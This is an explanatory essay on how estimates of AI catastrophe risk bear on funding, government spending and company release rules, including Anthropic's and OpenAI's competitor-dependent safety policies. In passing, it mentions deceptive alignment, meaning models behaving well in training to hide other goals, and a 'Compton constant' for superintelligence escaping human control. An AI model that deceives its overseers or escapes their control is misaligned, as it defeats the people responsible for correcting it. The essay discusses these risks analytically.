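A developer with a clear lead can also pause for extra safety work and still finish first. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a small number of months, so the pause would be short.

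### When the same gamble helps or harms

Slowing down can also be a gamble. A moratorium could give safety researchers the time they need, but Bostrom warns that it could drive AI work into secret military programmes or towards less scrupulous developers. Hardware and methods could also keep improving during the moratorium, so AI would advance explosively when it ended.

Suppose a measure is equally likely to halve the risk of catastrophe or to double it, capped at 100%. If the baseline risk is 90%, the measure leaves it at either 45% or 100%. The average is 72.5%, so the measure lowers the expected risk by 17.5 percentage points. If the baseline is 10%, the measure leaves the risk at either 5% or 20%. The average is 12.5%, so the measure raises the expected risk by 2.5 points.

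If the risk starts at 90%, the measure helps on average, because bad luck can add only 10 points while good luck removes 45. If the risk starts at 10%, the measure does harm on average, because bad luck adds 10 points and good luck removes only 5. The measure breaks even at a starting risk of two thirds. Carl Shulman has pointed out more generally that the level of risk can determine whether an intervention does good or harm. Two people who agree about what the measure might do should therefore vote differently if one starts at 10% and the other at 90%.

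The pessimist's gain depends on whether the measure halves the probability of catastrophe or the odds. If it is equally likely to halve or double the odds, a 90% risk becomes either about 82% or 95%, an average of 88%. The measure still lowers the risk, but by less than 2 points, and the break-even baseline is then 50%. A pessimist tempted by a desperate measure should therefore ask whether anything could really cut the risk from 90% to 45%.

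The gamble is also much better if people can tell whether the measure is working and cancel it without lasting damage if it isn't. In the first version, a 90% risk would then fall to 67.5% on average and a 10% risk to 7.5%, so the optimist and the pessimist should both be willing to try it.

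## How much to spend on AI risk compared with other problems

A donor who agrees that AI is dangerous still has to decide how much money to take from other problems. In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Harsimony argues that this doesn't require a precise estimate, because any risk above 1% already makes AI the largest existential risk. Carl Shulman replied in a comment that his own work on setting priorities had taught him the opposite. He said he would happily take robust, broadly believed figures over billions of dollars for reducing the risk.

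Harsimony was surprised, and asked whether Shulman would really rather know for certain that the risk was 10% than spend billions on lowering it. Shulman had asked for figures that other people would believe too, and his preference would be strange if only he learned them. He expected the figures to influence how much accidental risk companies and governments accept, how long they delay a release for safety testing, and whether researchers prepare in advance. Governments can spend far more than donors, so a figure that changed their plans could easily be worth billions. A low figure would also be useful, because donors could move their money elsewhere.

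Knowing that AI is the largest risk also doesn't tell a donor how to divide a budget. Suppose a foundation funds work on AI and on engineered pandemics, and puts the pandemic risk at 0.5%. Suppose also that each doubling of its spending on a problem removes a fixed share of the original risk. The foundation then does best by dividing its money in proportion to each risk multiplied by the share that a doubling removes, because the last dollar spent on each problem then reduces risk by the same amount.

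| AI risk | AI's share of the budget if a doubling removes the same share of both risks | AI's share if a doubling removes only a tenth as large a share of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 17% |
| 5% | 91% | 50% |
| 20% | 98% | 80% |

If both risks are equally easy to reduce, AI gets most of the money at every level of AI risk from 1% to 20%, as harsimony would expect. But the share left for pandemics falls from 33% to 2% over that range, which matters a lot to people who work on pandemics. If AI risk is ten times harder to reduce, a 1% AI risk gets only a sixth of the budget, even though it is twice the pandemic risk.

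### The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

When the FTX Future Fund offered its prizes in 2022, it was deciding how to give away hundreds of millions of dollars, and it published the levels of risk at which it would rethink its plans. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control of AGI, assuming someone developed AGI by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose work moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

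The 15% assumed that AGI would arrive and left out the danger that people would use AI to seize power, which the fund listed separately, so it was not an overall probability of doom. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. His probability that AGI would arrive by 2070 and then cause such a catastrophe was therefore between 3% and 9%. The fund also offered $500,000 for moving the 20% estimate to 10% or 45%, because the date of AGI mattered to its plans.

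The fund thought it might discover that its work on AI was a misguided distraction, that it should concentrate on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Any of these discoveries would have changed how it spent its money, but it didn't publish a budget for each level of risk. A commenter on *is ai forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* guessed that the fund might spend almost exclusively on AI if someone won the largest prize by showing that the risk was very high. Beckstead explained that the fund rewarded only large changes because they had clearer consequences for its work and were easier for the judges to recognise.

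Even so, they are evidence against the claim that only the order of magnitude matters. The fund was willing to pay half a million dollars to learn that 7% or 35% was a better estimate than 15%, though both are within a factor of two and a half of it.

FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned before anyone could learn what the fund would have done at a probability of 7% or 35%. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

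Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes. One of its two questions was almost the same as the Future Fund's: how likely is an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070? The employees who judged the essays gave answers from about 5% to about 50%. That range is wider than the gap between the Future Fund's 7% and 35%, so an organisation can evidently make grants without its staff first agreeing on the number.

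Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest set no thresholds for winning. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the spread of probability around it, or by identifying a question worth researching. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. One winner argued that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default, meaning that they would behave well in training only to hide other goals. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft considered the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. He announced no change in Open Philanthropy's grants, so the contest doesn't show how much a new estimate is worth to a funder.

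### What a government should pay

Governments already put a price on reducing people's risk of death. An official can use it to estimate the benefit of a safety programme:

benefit = number of people × value of a statistical life × reduction in each person's risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together save one life on average. Economists estimate it from surveys and from people's behaviour, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous work.

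Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to assess a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. If the programme lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.

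The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at between $7 million and $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays for everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. That reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the programme's cost, which they estimate at less than $400 billion.

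The baseline risk matters here only because a programme can't remove more risk than there is. Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 1.85% per decade. A $400 billion programme breaks even if it removes 0.062 percentage points, or about a thirtieth of that risk. If the risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even, and it is much harder to believe that it could. An official therefore needs a rough idea of the baseline, though Shulman and Thornley note that it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

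The estimate of 0.1 percentage points, which determines how much the programme is worth, is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the current evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If the government also used a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

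They assess the three dangers together, so their result doesn't prove that AI spending on its own is worthwhile. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, and work on AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. Under their most cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a particular set of AI grants would achieve it.

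A second programme may also achieve less than the first. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is adopted second would remove only a quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley expect that spending far beyond what an ordinary cost-benefit test justifies would reduce existential risk only a little further, both for this reason and because the best measures already pass the test.

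Their case for the programme doesn't depend on concern for future generations. A government that considered the loss of all future generations overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. About 80% of the programme's benefit, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so its benefits would exceed its cost even if the government counted only them. Other countries would benefit too, and could share the cost. A $1 trillion programme that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, at least on the cautious assumptions, but could be a good investment for a group of countries.

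### Jones's estimate of the best budget

Instead of testing one programme, Jones calculates how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk. In his model, AI poses a single risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a period of about ten years. If people spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. It also costs people more, because they have less left to live on.

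In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which is removable. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) on safety would remove half of the removable part. He again values a life at $10 million, and he ignores future generations. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The table shows the best yearly budget for other levels of risk and for much less effective spending. Jones gives 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2%, and the other figures come from solving his equation.

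| Risk without spending | Best budget if a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | Best budget if a year's GDP removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | nothing | nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | 8% |
| 10% | 40% | 49% |

People should start spending once the risk exceeds about 0.24% if spending is fairly effective, but only once it reaches about 1.6% if spending is much less effective. A 1% risk can therefore justify a very large budget or none, depending on how effective the spending is. Above the threshold, the exact risk matters less. If spending is fairly effective, a 10% risk justifies only two and a half times as much spending as a 1% risk.

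When spending reduces risk more effectively, the best budget can be smaller. If spending a full year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget falls from 15.8% of GDP to 12.5%, because it takes less money to remove most of that risk.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where the best budget was zero fell to 13%.

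A government can't work out exactly what to spend from these runs. It has to choose one budget without knowing which run is closest to the truth, and the average of the runs' best budgets isn't necessarily the best choice. There is stronger evidence that it should spend more than it does now. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business in January 2026 that he couldn't give the exact figure, but that it was far above current spending. He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that people don't need to believe the risk is 90% to justify action on that scale.

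Jones's results support harsimony on this point, since a government that spends almost nothing can decide to spend more without knowing whether the risk is 2% or 20%. But the argument depends on the money being reasonably effective, and Jones's range for effectiveness runs from useless to almost perfect. Jones also applies the value of a statistical life to a risk of one in 100, although researchers often estimate that value from risks of about one in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.055 percentage points, or 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, is much closer to the risks for which people's choices have shown what they would pay.

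### If every century is equally dangerous

People who do count future generations usually assume that a higher risk makes prevention more urgent. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that this is often wrong. Suppose each century of human existence is worth v, and humanity has the same probability r of going extinct in every century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

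v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is therefore

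f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of removing a given fraction of the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and the future at stake is worth five centuries. Removing a tenth of a 2% risk raises it by only 0.2 points, but the future at stake is worth 50 centuries. Both actions are therefore worth a tenth of a century. A pessimist thinks the action is more likely to prevent extinction, but also expects humanity to die out sooner afterwards.

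An action that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century if the risk stays at 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it stays at 20%. Multiplying the reduction by a fixed loss doesn't account for this, because the loss gets smaller as the danger to later centuries grows.

In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. That is still a lot, since removing a thousandth of the risk is worth a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for everyone alive. But it is far less than people expect if they imagine a future that lasts millions of years, and work on poverty or disease could compete with reducing the risk.

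Even under more optimistic assumptions about the future, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for prevention. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth five centuries like the present one when the risk is 2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. Removing a tenth of the risk in every future century would still be worth only five ninths of a century at a risk of 20%.

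None of this affects calculations that count only people alive today. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad accepts that some safety work may be cheap enough for its benefits to those people to justify it. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes.

### If the danger will pass

The result changes if the risk is high now but will soon fall, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, r₁. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

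f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r₁)/r₁.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than one century. The second part is the better chance of reaching the long, safe future afterwards. If the danger lasts only one century, the formula simplifies to

f × r × v/r₁.

The current risk r matters again here, and a higher r makes the action more valuable. If risk later falls to 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of the present risk adds 20 centuries to the expected future when that risk is 20%, but only 2 centuries when it is 2%. People who survive this century can expect the same long future whatever the present risk was, so the action's value is simply the reduction in risk multiplied by a fixed loss.

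The danger has to pass quickly, though. This table assumes a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

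Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving. The second is almost certain to die, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time that is left.

He doubts that the danger will pass soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. People who expect it to fall a hundredfold or more have to explain why, and he examines three explanations.

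The first is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that the improvements people describe would be too small. For instance, if countries acted together, each would consider the whole world instead of only its own citizens. But that would make the danger only 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15%. Governments could also give more weight to future people, but voters might not accept a government much more patient than they are.

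Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic explanation. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they should spend enough on safety to bring the risk close to zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that it treats consumption as the cause of the danger, when the main worries about AI and biological weapons are about technology. The argument also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but because safety benefits every country, each would prefer that others pay for it.

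The last explanation is that people will settle other planets. That would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

Thorstad's three objections are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast of safety, but they don't address the explanation that matters most for AI. An AI system under human control, or a single government with such a system, might manage all the other dangers and end the period of danger. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated to discuss there. Anyone who expects superintelligence this century, and thinks it will either destroy humanity or protect it, has a specific reason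 to expect a short period of danger.

Even a modest chance that the danger will pass can greatly increase the value of reducing risk now. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 20 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, or about 2.1 centuries on average. If the donor gives the first case only a 1% chance, the average falls to 0.3 centuries. Two donors who both put this century's risk at 20% could therefore disagree by a factor of seven about the value of the same project.

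## Fixed limits and marginal risk in company and government rules

Donors can judge each grant separately, but companies and governments often decide in advance which AI systems a developer may build or release. A fixed limit forbids building or releasing a system if its risk exceeds a stated level, whatever other developers do. A marginal rule forbids this only if the system adds too much to the risk that would exist without it.

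A system can break a fixed limit on risk but satisfy a marginal rule. Suppose a system carries a 3% risk of catastrophe because it could help terrorists make a weapon. A fixed limit of 2% would forbid its release. But if terrorists can already get nearly the same help from a rival's system, the release might add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and a marginal rule would allow it.

### Five developers who all pass

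Suppose a government wants to keep the total risk from AI at or below 5%, and lets developers release any system that adds no more than 2 percentage points. Five developers release systems one after another, and each system adds 1.5 points to the total.

| Developer | Total risk before release | Total risk after release | Adds 2 points or less? | Total still within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 1.5% | yes | yes |
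| Second | 1.5% | 3% | yes | yes |
| Third | 3% | 4.5% | yes | yes |
| Fourth | 4.5% | 6% | yes | no |
| Fifth | 6% | 7.5% | yes | no |

All five systems pass the marginal test, but the fourth release takes the total risk past 5%. A fixed limit of 2% on each system wouldn't have helped, because each carries only 1.5%. A limit on the total would stop the fourth developer, even though its system is no more dangerous than the first developer's. The government could instead allow each developer one percentage point of risk, but it would need to know how many developers there will be.

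A marginal rule can also limit the relative increase in risk instead of the absolute increase. If each of the five developers in turn may raise the existing risk by a tenth, a 10% risk can grow to about 16%, and the fifth developer is allowed to add more percentage points than the first.

### Fixed limits and the Compton constant

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts an interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly lower. The story is doubtful because the scientists who analysed the danger warned that the reaction might spread in ways they had not allowed for. However, Compton apparently never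 corrected the account.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Max Tegmark and colleagues, gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The paper proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. Tegmark and his colleagues note that experts disagree on its value, and hope that their model of how people could use AI systems to oversee stronger ones will eventually help to estimate it.

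The Compton constant covers a single attempt to keep control, so a limit on it can still allow a high total risk, as can a limit for each new model. If each attempt has a 1% risk of failure, people have about a 90% chance of keeping control through ten attempts, but only about a 37% chance through 100.

A precise limit is also hard to apply if risk estimates vary widely. Physicists once used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to put an upper bound on the chance that a particle collider would cause a catastrophe. The bound ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. If the limit were three in a million, approval of the collider would depend on which assumptions the regulator accepted.

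### What companies and the EU use instead

AI companies have generally avoided limits of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds for their most important decisions. Companies that had defined which systems were too risky to release used capability thresholds, such as whether a system could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon.

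The paper discusses both direct and indirect uses of risk thresholds. A company uses a threshold directly if it estimates a system's risk and compares the estimate with the limit. It could also use one indirectly, for instance to decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The indirect use is more practical because developers can test a system's capabilities, but nobody can test the probability of a catastrophe. However, risk also depends on the safeguards and on who has access to the system.

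Anthropic still describes many risks in words. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Two readers could agree with both claims with quite different probabilities in mind.

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this threshold by July 2026, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration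 of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it doesn't show that the risk has become unacceptable.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and reduce, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains. Companies define their own risk tiers and justify which risks they accept. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU's AI Act, has sections on the company's risk tiers and on how it justifies the risks it accepts.

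### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety policy used to set something closer to a fixed limit, though without a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, under the earlier policy the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

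The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, these are:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
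| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protections as far as it can tell, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the total risk may be especially high. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow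 or stop.

It is also unclear when the commitments begin. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model probably had not met it. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or say when Anthropic expects them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model.

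Anthropic has a separate procedure for marginal arguments, which justify going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks. If the company makes such an argument when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the argument easier to examine, but Anthropic doesn't state how much added risk would be too much.

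OpenAI has a similar clause. When it introduced its rules for severe risks, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

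That last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither's standards may fall below the other's. But a third company without the clause could still give both a reason to lower their standards. The condition about overall risk is a marginal test and, like Anthropic's, has no numerical threshold.

Both policies may change again. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports. In November, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

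### Choosing the baseline

Anthropic defines a marginal argument as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The outcome of such an argument depends on which risks count as unavoidable. Suppose a release would bring the risk of a catastrophic attack to 3%, and a marginal rule allows developers to add at most half a percentage point. The release would comply only if the unavoidable risk from other systems were at least 2.5%.

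| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Change from the release | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best AI models of 2023 exist | 0.5% | +2.5 points | no |
| Only today's models exist | 2% | +1 point | no |
| Rivals also release the models they are expected to release soon | 2.8% | +0.2 points | yes |
| The company never existed, and less careful rivals took its place | 3.4% | −0.4 points | yes |

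The release and the resulting risk are the same in every row. A company deciding about this one release should use the third baseline if its forecast of its rivals is accurate, because that baseline describes what would happen if the company held back. But the company benefits from predicting that its rivals will release dangerous models soon, and outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

Using today's models avoids that forecast but lets the baseline rise with every release. If each new model may add half a point to the risk from existing models, ten releases can add 5 points without breaking the rule. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace scarce experts who would be needed in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Better models from other companies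 therefore don't make the threshold harder to cross. But a fixed baseline also counts dangers that a company can no longer prevent.

The last baseline resembles a claim by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company that develops AI carefully and inspires others to do the same could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. That may be a good reason to found the company, but it isn't enough to justify releasing a particular model. The company would still exist if it held the model back, and might reduce the risk even more.

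Rivals' plans may also depend on what the company does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead the race pushes others to race too. If he is right, Anthropic helps cause some of the risk that it treats as unavoidable. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company is better placed to spread good practices.

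### Whether a lone pause helps

The main argument for marginal rules is that a developer who stops alone may prevent very little. Suppose five developers have systems that could give terrorists the same help. One system alone creates a 4% risk, and each additional system adds 0.2 percentage points because terrorists have another chance to get past the safeguards. With all five systems, the risk is 4.8%, and if one developer withdraws, it falls only to 4.6%.

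Pausing alone could even make matters worse. Anthropic warns that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened.

But all five developers can use the same argument. Each assumes the other four systems will exist, calculates that its own adds only 0.2 points, and continues. The whole 4.8% risk would disappear if all five stopped, but their separate contributions add up to only 1 point, so no developer takes responsibility for the other 3.8.

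A developer could promise to stop if all the others do. It would lose little if they refused, and if every developer made and kept the promise, they would remove the whole risk. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is somewhat similar, but it applies only once there is strong evidence that those competitors can make a convincing case that they have contained the risk. If every developer made only that commitment, they could all wait for someone else to go first.

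Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show whether he objects mainly to a pause that only some parties join or to any pause.

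Companies sometimes slow down without an agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic later postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. The delays show that companies can withstand short pauses, but not that such pauses reduce the total risk.

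Under a fixed limit, a company can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to its competitors. The limit works best when a government applies it to every developer, because then none has to stop alone. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use or commercial release when the risk is unacceptable. Regulators would still have to decide what level of risk is unacceptable and how to divide the permitted total among developers. A country that stops its developers would also be acting alone if other countries continued.

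### From p(doom) to a decision about one system

A person's p(doom) covers every advanced AI system that anyone may build, while a release rule usually concerns one system. So p(doom) is not comparable to such a rule's limit, or to Bostrom's cut-offs for launching superintelligence.

Suppose someone has a p(doom) of 20% and expects developers to release 100 powerful systems. If all the systems are equally dangerous, each carries a risk of about 0.2%, and all of them would fall below a fixed limit of 1%. If all the danger comes from one system, that system carries a 20% risk. The limit would then forbid one release, but nobody could tell which one from p(doom) alone.

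A low p(doom) also does not justify approving a system that has failed a safety test. The estimate may be low only because the forecaster expects regulators to block such systems.

Even if a government limits the total risk from AI, regulators can't use p(doom) to decide whether to allow the next release. If the government has promised to keep that risk below 5% and someone still puts p(doom) at 20%, she probably expects the government to fail. She may think that regulators will misjudge a system, that a company will evade them or that another country will build something they can't control. Each of these failures calls for a different change to the rules.

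## The probability of a good outcome

Regulators write release rules to prevent catastrophes, but preventing them doesn't guarantee a good future. Some people would rather ask how likely AI is to turn out well, which can mean either of two probabilities.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 100% minus p(doom), so a p(doom) of 20% and an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe are the same estimate. The probability of a good outcome is the chance that a future with advanced AI meets a stated standard of success, such as nearly everyone living a longer, freer and more comfortable life than people do today. Even if p(doom) is 20%, this probability can be far below 80%, because many futures would be neither catastrophic nor good.

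### Futures in between

Gita, Hugo and Ingrid are invented forecasters who use the same definitions of catastrophe and success.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Neither | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Hugo | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Ingrid | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Gita and Hugo have the same p(doom), but Hugo's probability of a good outcome is two and a half times Gita's. Gita and Ingrid agree about the chance of a good outcome, but Ingrid's probability of a catastrophe is more than three times Gita's.

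Gita's 50% could cover very different futures. An existential catastrophe destroys most of the future's potential, so a future that permanently loses a third of its potential falls between an existential catastrophe and a good outcome. So does a future in which a treaty stops AI development for a long time and life goes on much as it does now.

AI might also turn out to be less powerful than people expect. A reader of Hanania thinks much of the probability that humanity survives comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. The reader therefore thinks it is a mistake to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, because an AI that could cure every disease could probably also kill everyone.

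Suppose superhuman AI doesn't arrive in any of Gita's in-between futures. It then has a 50% chance of arriving, and 20 of those 50 percentage points are catastrophes. If someone builds superhuman AI, her risk of catastrophe is therefore 40%, twice her p(doom). Hearing that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe could badly mislead anyone deciding whether to build it.

The two measures can also rank projects differently. Suppose a government can afford either better security at AI companies or a programme that shares AI's benefits with poor countries. Gita thinks security would move 5 percentage points of probability from catastrophe to in-between futures, and sharing would move 5 points from in-between futures to good ones.

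| Programme | p(doom) | Probability of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 30% |
| Security | 15% | 30% |
| Sharing | 20% | 35% |

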